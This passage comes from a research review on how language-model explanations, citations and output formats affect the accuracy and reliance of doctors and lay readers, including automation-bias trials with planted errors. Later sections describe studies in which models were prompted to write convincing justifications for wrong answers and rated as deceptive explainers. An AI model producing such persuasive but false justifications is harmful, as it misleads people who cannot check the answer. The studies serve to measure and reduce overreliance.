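P(correct, enforced) = P(correct) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ) ≥ P(correct)

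The proof assumes that the reasoning is already written and that the format allows the correct answer exactly as the model would write it. It therefore doesn't cover formats that constrain the reasoning.

Two other studies found large losses from enforcement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 percentage points but Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, 91.5% of the entries were correct. With enforcement, only 48% were correct, and nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

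Ray argues that very small models have little capacity to spare for formatting. But every entry was already valid without enforcement, so software that blocked only invalid tokens would have had almost nothing to block. The loss more likely came from the enforcement software, which may have blocked the spacing or field order the model would otherwise have used, or from some other difference between the two set-ups. This fits Ray's finding that another model's accuracy depended on which enforcement software was used. Enforcement did help one of the small models, SmolLM2, which often produced invalid JSON without it.

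The complexity of the format also matters. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested several models on hard mathematics problems with a long JSON template. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62% to 34%. About nine of those 28 points came from the longer instructions, since a prose version of them lowered accuracy by that much. With a short template that had one field for reasoning, its accuracy fell by almost nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% with the long template, mostly because it reached the length limit, and recovered to 84% when the limit was raised.

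Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 89%, which Fan attributes to spare capacity. However, when Fan later repeated the test with the long template, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan suspects a change on the provider's servers and keeps the original figure, but the rerun leaves real doubt about whether strong models are unaffected.

The findings are more consistent on the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and then put the result into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. In Fan's tests, it recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

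Klymenko's models had to give their own verdicts in JSON too, so they might have scored higher if they had been allowed to reason first. The best of them scored 31 percentage points below the detectors, a larger gap than most of the losses these studies attribute to format.

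## Radiologists who were given correct and incorrect explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help doctors decide when to accept its diagnoses. The participants were 101 radiologists in the United States, with 14 years of medical experience on average. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz, but the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of picking one from a list.

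A control group of 24 radiologists worked without a model. The others were randomly assigned to see GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

- **Short answer** (24 radiologists): GPT-4's reply to the prompt "Diagnose the patient", about 63 words long on average.
- **List** (30 radiologists): five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification, in about 209 words.
- **Step-by-step explanation** (23 radiologists): one diagnosis with the reasoning behind it, in about 189 words.

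The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in. They describe the short answer as a diagnosis without an explanation, but it often included a sentence or two of reasons.

One patient was a 59-year-old woman, blind in her right eye for years, whose scans showed a mass in the eye socket and growths in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. Spitzer and colleagues print all three outputs for her case, and both the diagnosis and the reasons for it changed with the format. The short answer was metastatic cancer, probably from the eye and possibly a melanoma. The list put metastatic carcinoma, a different kind of cancer, first and never mentioned melanoma. The step-by-step explanation correctly named metastatic melanoma of the eye.

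Even the correct explanation had a flaw. One step is titled "Pathological Confirmation" but describes only the surgery to remove the eye, done partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis. The case description doesn't include the result of the tissue examination.

The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations did best:

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help, in percentage points (95% interval) |
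|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

A gain of 12.2 points means about two and a half more correct diagnoses out of 20. The step-by-step group also beat the list group by 9.7 points (*p* = 0.004) and the short-answer group by 7.2 (*p* = 0.040). The lead over short answers is less certain, because adjusting for all six comparisons between the four groups with Holm's method, as in the Spanish residency exam study, would raise its *p*-value to 0.16.

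### How often radiologists followed GPT-4

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct a model's errors. They base this on adherence, the share of cases in which a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's. Where GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, the figures below count matches with the first one.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | Its explanation | Short answer | List | Step-by-step |
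|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Correct | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step explanations and 30.6% of those with short answers and wrong reasons, which suggests that reading the steps did not help them notice errors. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the steps were wrong, although false steps should have made them more doubtful. According to the paper's caption for these results, the explanation's correctness "has a limited impact on adherence across different advice types".

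A simpler account is that the radiologists relied on their own reading of the scans, which they could do whatever the format of the model's answer. Encouragingly, nearly 190 words of faulty reasoning made a wrong diagnosis no more persuasive than a short answer did.

The comparison with lists fits the researchers' claim better, because radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis on a list in 63–80% of cases. But reasoning isn't the only difference between a list and a step-by-step explanation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor who reads five named options is less likely to think of a sixth, and cite experiments from the 1970s in which people overlooked possibilities missing from a diagram of causes. If so, the difference in results shows a drawback of lists rather than a benefit of reasoning steps.

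LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, told the public that short answers and lists without further detail can lead to misplaced confidence. The adherence figures support this for lists but not for short answers.

Doctors who agree with a model's wrong diagnosis might have been wrong without it too, so high adherence doesn't always mean that the model misled them. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed the same slides with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them (77.5%). But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist's diagnosis had changed from correct to wrong. Spitzer and colleagues can't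 tell how often the model misled their radiologists in this way, because each radiologist saw every case only once.

### Where the gain over short answers came from

The step-by-step group received more accurate advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly in that format and 15 in short answers. The adherence figures allow an estimate of how much this difference mattered.

The 23 radiologists followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses in 90.8% of answers when the explanation was correct and in 94.0% when the explanation was wrong. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers only if GPT-4's 16 correct diagnoses split evenly, with eight correct explanations (167 of 184 answers followed GPT-4) and eight wrong ones (173 of 184). Half of the correct diagnoses would then have wrong explanations, compared with the 35.5% that Jin and colleagues found for GPT-4V on the same quiz.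 For the short answers, the same method gives 281 of 312 and 39 of 48.

Following a correct diagnosis produces a correct answer. As a share of all the answers in each group, these come to:

- Step-by-step: (167 + 173) / 460 = 73.9%
- Short answer: (281 + 39) / 480 = 66.7%

The difference is 7.2 points, the same as the step-by-step group's whole lead, so correct answers about the patients GPT-4 got wrong must have added about the same amount to both groups' scores. About 4.5 of those points come from GPT-4's one extra correct diagnosis. The rest come from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses slightly more often, 92% of the time rather than 89%.

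The step-by-step group had four wrong diagnoses to correct and the short-answer group had five, so the step-by-step group may have corrected a slightly larger share. But its advantage on those cases can't have been more than about six percentage points, because the paper reports that GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists.

That comparison also shows how hard it is to correct a model. The step-by-step group rejected 64 of the 92 wrong diagnoses it saw, but it also rejected 28 correct ones. GPT-4 outscored the group, so the radiologists must have replaced fewer than 28 of those 64 wrong diagnoses with the right one. A radiologist who copied every diagnosis without reading the explanation would have scored 80%, more than the group's average.

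Spitzer and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. The step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the short-answer group's odds of a correct diagnosis, and 2.8 times the list group's. This is the best evidence that the format itself helped. However, GPT-4 made only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, and they didn't all concern the same patients, so one or two unusually misleading cases could have had a large influence.

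The other analysis included only patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct, or equally wrong, in all three formats. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight patients. Radiologists diagnosed 77.6% of these cases correctly without help, 89.6% with short answers, 94.0% with step-by-step explanations and 95.8% with lists. The step-by-step format had no significant effect, and the list group was the most accurate, although it had been the least accurate of the three in the main analysis.

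The researchers object that this restriction removes the cases where help made the most difference. Eight patients are too few to rule out a benefit, but the excluded cases are also the ones where the formats differed in correctness, so they can't show the effect of format alone.

The restricted analysis also casts doubt on the adherence table, because it gives 94.0% for the step-by-step group, which is again 173 of 184 answers. If those eight patients are the ones with correct explanations, the paper has 90.8% and 94.0% the wrong way round. Even then, a wrong explanation would have lowered adherence to a correct diagnosis by only about three points.

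The researchers also used an old model. They ran the experiment in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes and usually reason before answering, whatever format the user requests, so asking for steps may no longer improve the diagnosis. The errors that current models still make could be harder to spot.

Some evidence suggests that visible reasoning from newer models does not solve the problem. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians saw reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3, which could use tools to check its work. They still ranked 49 incorrect outputs highest for reliance, though the study measured intended rather than actual reliance. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians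 but not specialists. Biased responses greatly reduced that benefit, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can test more directly whether doctors catch a model's errors by planting errors in its advice. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice despite evidence against it, and researchers studied it first in aviation and later in medicine.

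In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), a well-known study from before doctors widely used language models, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion called BI-RADS. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and told the radiologists it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong.

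In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with 20 radiology residents in Turkey. The residents read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a brief interpretation. The estimate was deliberately wrong for about half of the reports. The table gives correct BI-RADS ratings for the mammography study and correct recommendations, such as a biopsy or routine screening, for the residents.

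| Readers | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography study, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammography study, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammography study, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In both studies, wrong advice affected the least experienced readers most. When the reports described a cancer, wrong advice cut the junior residents' correct recommendations from 92% to 48%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found the same pattern among readers of brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 readings unremarkable, down from 19. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable either way.

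The studies conflict on whether experience is enough protection. The senior residents lost almost nothing, while the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study lost 37 points. This may be because the residents could check the estimates more easily. Their reports already described what the scans showed, and the false risk estimates differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points. In the mammography study, radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, and the system had just been right ten times in a row.

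Neither study isolates the effect of explanations, because the advice was mainly a category or a number. Neither study included readings without AI, so each gap combines the benefit of correct advice with any harm from wrong advice.

### Language models and trained physicians

In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group got the advice unaltered, while the other got advice in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases.

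Three physicians scored each participant's diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. They didn't know which group the participant was in. The group given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the group given flawed advice and 90.5% of the time in the other group. After adjustment, that gap was 18.3 points.

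These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores in the affected cases by about 28 points for reasoning and about 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis.

In the trial, a course in AI did not prevent harm from wrong advice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm, because all the physicians had taken it. No group worked without ChatGPT, so it is also unclear whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice would have. The trial also didn't vary the diagnosis and the explanation separately.

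Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of its advice for each case, with a red, amber or green light. The researchers averaged ratings from three models from other families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

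This remedy uses other models to check the advice, instead of leaving the physician to find the flaw by reading the reasons. It may work less well on errors that a model makes naturally. The other models are likely to detect a mistake that a researcher inserted, but if all the models share a misconception, they may approve a wrong answer. The trial also doesn't measure how much harm the errors did, because both groups saw flawed advice.

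Other experiments compared wrong advice with no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied decisions about treating acute respiratory failure, using a predictive AI rather than a language model. Inaccurate predictions made clinicians significantly less accurate than they were without the AI, and increased both unnecessary and missed treatment. Withholding the inaccurate predictions restored much of the accuracy, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment, possibly because they found the missing predictions reassuring.

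Something similar happened in an eye-tracking study of breast screening that Sánchez describes. Ten British screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI. Without AI, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but with AI only 39%.

People follow wrong advice from humans as well as from machines. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

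Earlier research mostly suggests that explanations do not reliably protect people against wrong advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when they came with visual explanations, and Umerenkov and colleagues found that written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a model's diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) also concludes from earlier research that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

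### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A citation gives a doctor something definite to check, which a reasoning step often does not. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors can use citations to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers built a system that retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout answer based on those passages.

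Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. The physician answered without help.
2. The physician saw the system's answer and the cited passages, and rated whether each passage supported the answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the system's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. Because each physician answered before and after seeing the advice, the study separates harmful changes from errors the physician would have made anyway. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong advice came from the system itself.

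The citations influenced which advice physicians accepted, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the physician was wrong and the system right, the physician switched to the correct answer in 76.9% of cases where at least one passage seemed supportive, and in 34.0% where none did. When the physician was right and the system wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) where no passage seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) where one did.

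No passage can prove that a wrong answer is correct, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians mistook passages about the right disease or drug for such proof. A reader can check that a source exists and discusses the right subject, and still miss that it doesn't support the conclusion.

But the causal link is uncertain. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. The drop from 92% to 35% is also based on only 48 decisions. To test whether misleading citations cause the harm, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs correct and incorrect answers with passages that support them, merely match the topic, or contradict them.

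The same design would settle much of the dispute about step-by-step explanations. Spitzer and colleagues used whatever GPT-4 produced, so their step-by-step group never saw a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, and the cases with wrong explanations may have been harder or easier than the rest. An experiment could instead show radiologists the same patient and diagnosis, giving some of them sound steps and others faulty ones. If explanations help doctors spot errors, those who see faulty steps should reject the diagnosis more often.

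### Evidence from real care

The harm in these experiments was a wrong answer about a written case or a scan, and no patient was affected. Spitzer and colleagues did not assess how dangerous each wrong diagnosis would have been. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed text cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor in a real consultation is still gathering information when the advice arrives.

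The experiments also contain far more errors than good clinical systems should make. The advice was wrong in half of the cases that Qazi's flawed-advice group saw, and in 12 of the 40 test mammograms in the 2023 experiment. Doctors might be less watchful when errors are rare, so the chance of missing any one error could be higher in practice. But total harm could be smaller, because there would be fewer errors to miss.

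AI can improve care despite automation bias. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial didn't test whether written explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes.

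*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed real patients and prepared material for their specialists. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of specialists who had this material from the notes of those who did not, which suggests that specialists weren't simply copying the model's assessments. However, the researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

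Planting dangerous errors in the care of real patients would be unethical, so evidence on this question will have to come from mistakes that models make on their own. Hospitals could record the doctor's opinion before showing the model's answer, then follow up the cases where the two differ. Legal claims may soon provide evidence too. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor in a patient's care.

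## Readers who cannot check the answer themselves

The radiologists could study the scans and reach their own diagnosis, but many people who ask a model a question don't know enough to answer it themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect such readers.

The participants were high-school graduates, who judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. People who studied these subjects at school can often follow an explanation of such a problem, but few can solve one. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

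The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, which differed in what came with the answer:

- nothing
- DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, by GPT-4o-mini
- a one-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek-V3 argued that the answer was correct
- arguments for and against the answer, also by DeepSeek-V3

The main measure was false trust, the share of the answers a reader judges correct that are actually wrong:

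false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Because half of the answers were wrong, a reader who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%.

| What came with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
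| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Some figures, such as the 75.0% recall for one-sided explanations, differ by about a point between the paper's tables. The differences are consistent with some calculations leaving out a participant.

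### How informative the explanations were

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read a reasoning trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance by 14 points for right answers and 4 points for wrong ones. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. The figures support "persuasive" better than "not informative", because uninformative text should have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

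False trust was also highest among participants who saw only the answer. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the participants in the other conditions came from the same population, so their lower false trust suggests that the explanations helped a little.

The researchers' figures show that every format brought false trust below the level for the bare answer, though they also describe arguments for and against as the only format that did. Both this format and the summaries led readers to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the researchers credit only arguments for and against with this result.

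The differences are small for a study of this size. The percentages for the bare answer and for the two-sided arguments are consistent with 24 participants and 192 judgments per group. Each group accepted 110 answers, of which 52 were wrong in one group and 45 in the other. The difference in false trust between the worst format and the best is therefore seven judgments.

Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these results. If every judgment were independent, the difference in accuracy between two conditions would have a margin of error of about ten points, and the largest difference is under seven. The clearest effect is that readers accepted right answers 15 points more often with a trace. That difference has a margin of 13 points, but it is also the largest of many possible comparisons. The study is too small to rank the formats or to show that any is uninformative.

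Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Among those who said they could not solve it, readers of one-sided explanations judged 51.2% of answers correctly, and their false trust was 53.6%. With only the answer, the figures were 46.7% and 54.3%. The one-sided explanations do look uninformative for this group, since accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Readers of traces did best, with 58.9% accuracy and 43.9% false trust, slightly ahead of readers of arguments for and against (56.7% and 45.9%). People who said they knew the solution were most accurate, at 80%, when they saw no explanation.

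### Arguments for and against

A one-sided explanation would raise acceptance because it gives the reader no reason to doubt the answer. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 a problem and an answer and prompted it to explain why the answer was correct. They did not tell it to check the answer, so it wrote justifications for wrong answers as well as right ones.

In 83% of cases, readers said the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. This was the highest share for any format, even though DeepSeek-V3 wrote the explanation afterwards without seeing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The actual reasoning traces had the lowest share, 56.5%.

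Readers who also see an argument against the answer can compare it with the argument in favour. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the integral of *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *eˣ*) from −π/2 to π/2 and correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The argument in favour is that *x*² cos *x* has the same value at *x* and −*x*, and 1/(1 + *eˣ*) and 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) add up to 1, so the integral equals that of *x*² cos *x* from 0 to π/2.

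The argument against the answer is that someone might misapply the symmetry, or might get −1 instead of 1 for a later integral and end up with π²/4 + 2. These are mistakes a person could make, but the argument doesn't show any mistake in the answer. Even a reader who has forgotten calculus could notice that. If the answer had been wrong, someone arguing well against it could have named the step that failed.

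This may be why the format did well, but the study didn't measure how often the objections identified a real error. Objections might also just make people more cautious. When people saw arguments for and against an answer instead of a one-sided explanation, their acceptance of wrong answers fell by 11 points and their acceptance of right answers fell by 6.

The method also depends on a model that can find the flaw in a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger than the small models in the medical studies. A weaker model that can't find its own mistakes would raise only hypothetical objections to wrong answers, as it would to right ones, and the reader couldn't use the objections to tell them apart.

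An earlier experiment had mixed results with two-sided explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people, 16 in each of five conditions, judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One-sided explanations from ChatGPT raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. Wikipedia passages raised it to 73%, but took two and a half minutes per claim to read instead of one. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its one-sided explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help. Showing ChatGPT's arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but readers were no more accurate overall than those who read the passages.

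One of the claims was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against this true claim by saying that people have proposed future missions, so more than one spacecraft must have visited, and that Neptune's 14 moons contradict "more than 13". These errors are obvious to anyone, which helps the reader reject the argument, but errors in an argument about an integral are much harder to see.

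### False trust when the model is often wrong

False trust depends on both the model's accuracy and the reader's judgment. Palod and colleagues fixed the model's accuracy at 50%, but their figures allow an estimate for models with other accuracy rates.

The estimate needs the rates at which readers of one-sided explanations accept right and wrong answers. The table that gives 75.0% for right answers also gives an accuracy of 58.3%. As half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Readers must therefore have rejected 2 × 58.3 − 75.0 = 41.6% of the wrong answers and accepted about 58%. If the model is right with probability *a*, then:

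false trust = 0.58(1 − *a*) / (0.75*a* + 0.58(1 − *a*))

Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers. If 900 are right, the reader accepts 675 right answers and 58 wrong ones, so false trust is 58 / 733, or about 8%. If only 600 are right, the reader accepts 450 right answers and 232 wrong ones, and false trust is 232 / 682, or about 34%. (Qwen3-8B's score on the Spanish residency exam was close to this, at 62%.) The same calculation for other formats gives:

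| Reader | False trust, model right 90% of the time | False trust, model right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 10% | 40% |
| Sees only the answer | 9% | 37% |
| Reads a one-sided explanation | 8% | 34% |
| Reads arguments for and against | 7% | 32% |

For these readers, the model's accuracy matters far more than the format of its explanation. Switching from the stronger model to the weaker one roughly quadruples false trust, while the best format lowers it by only a few points compared with giving the answer alone.

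The calculation assumes that acceptance rates stay the same when the model's accuracy changes, which probably isn't exactly true. People who use a model that is nearly always right may stop looking for errors and accept more of its wrong answers. A weak model might write visibly poor explanations, which readers would reject more often, but they lose that safeguard if the explanations are tidy.

### Sources and visible contradictions

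Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied which features of an explanation make readers suspicious. They had 308 American adults answer eight factual questions each, with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers chose two-answer questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Theta was right half the time, and its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

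| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, the increase was larger for right answers, as in the study of exam problems, but with sources it was larger for wrong ones.

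Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. The links were real and mostly accurate, unlike some of the citations models produce.

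Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. For example, one question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not inserted them, so the difference in agreement may partly reflect differences between the questions.

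A weak reasoner's wrong explanations may not contain these contradictions. Kim and colleagues produced theirs by asking ChatGPT to justify a wrong answer, and ChatGPT included the correct population figures, which revealed the error. A model with worse recall might have put South America's population at 300 million. Brazil's share would then have been 71%, and the explanation would have been consistent, hiding the original error.

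A consistent explanation from a weak model may therefore be more dangerous than a contradictory one. Suppose that a model is right 60% of the time and that readers accept 79% of its right answers, about the rate for explained answers in this experiment. If its wrong answers come with contradictory explanations, false trust is about 37%. Training the model to write more consistently without making it more accurate would raise false trust to about 41%. That is slightly worse than the 40% that would result from accepting every answer, because the experiment used questions that people tend to get wrong.

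Readers can also catch some invalid arguments without knowing the facts. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia before and after seeing a verdict from GPT-3. False verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and were then more persuasive than true verdicts with explanations. Participants found logically invalid explanations of false verdicts less credible. Neither trust in AI nor a habit of careful reflection reliably protected participants.

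Some of the labels in that study may be wrong, though. Danry and colleagues list "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, with the honest explanation that its paint is matte black. They label as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash, but flight recorders are orange. Five researchers had each checked the explanations independently, so even people who set out to verify a plausible explanation can get it wrong.

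### Explanations written to defend a wrong answer

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues asked models to argue for wrong answers to 500 common-sense questions. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of, and the options included "trouble" and "control". When told to defend "trouble", ChatGPT wrote that governments face many conflicts and challenges, and concluded that its option was "definitely correct". The prompt included an instruction not to admit that any other option was possible.

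Paid annotators rated how convincing the wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. Explanations by GPT-4 raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, while those by Claude and ChatGPT raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10. The researchers had picked the second-best answer to each question as the wrong answer, so a middling rating was not always a mistake.

They also used three open-weight models as evaluators. The ratings rose for two of them, Vicuna-33B (from 1.64 to 3.01) and WizardLM-70B (from 3.35 to 3.70), and barely changed for Mixtral-8x7B. These scores may be unreliable, because the paper prints identical ones for explanations by GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT, which looks like a copying error. The evaluators' ratings of individual explanations also did not correlate with the human ones.

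Ajwani and colleagues then tested whether the models could construct an argument for a different answer. They gave the models diagrams in which several paths led from a starting point to different answers, and asked for a path to an alternative answer. When the points had random names, the success rate of every model except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo dropped to zero as the diagrams grew. They infer that a model can write a convincing explanation by using suitable words and framing, even if it can't handle the logical structure.

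Their ratings only partly support this. GPT-4 could find the paths, and its explanations were also by far the most persuasive. The weaker models' explanations hardly raised readers' scores, but those readers had started with higher scores, which left less room for an increase. A model that reasons better may also be better at defending a wrong answer when asked to. Ajwani and colleagues recommend asking for reasons in favour of several answers, much like the two-sided explanations in the later study.

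### An explanation of a different case

If people or models respond to the mere presence of an explanation, irrelevant text should have much the same effect as a real explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. A conventional program made each forecast and listed how much each input had raised or lowered it. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 then turned the list into prose. The same two models, acting as judges, estimated how far off the forecast was.

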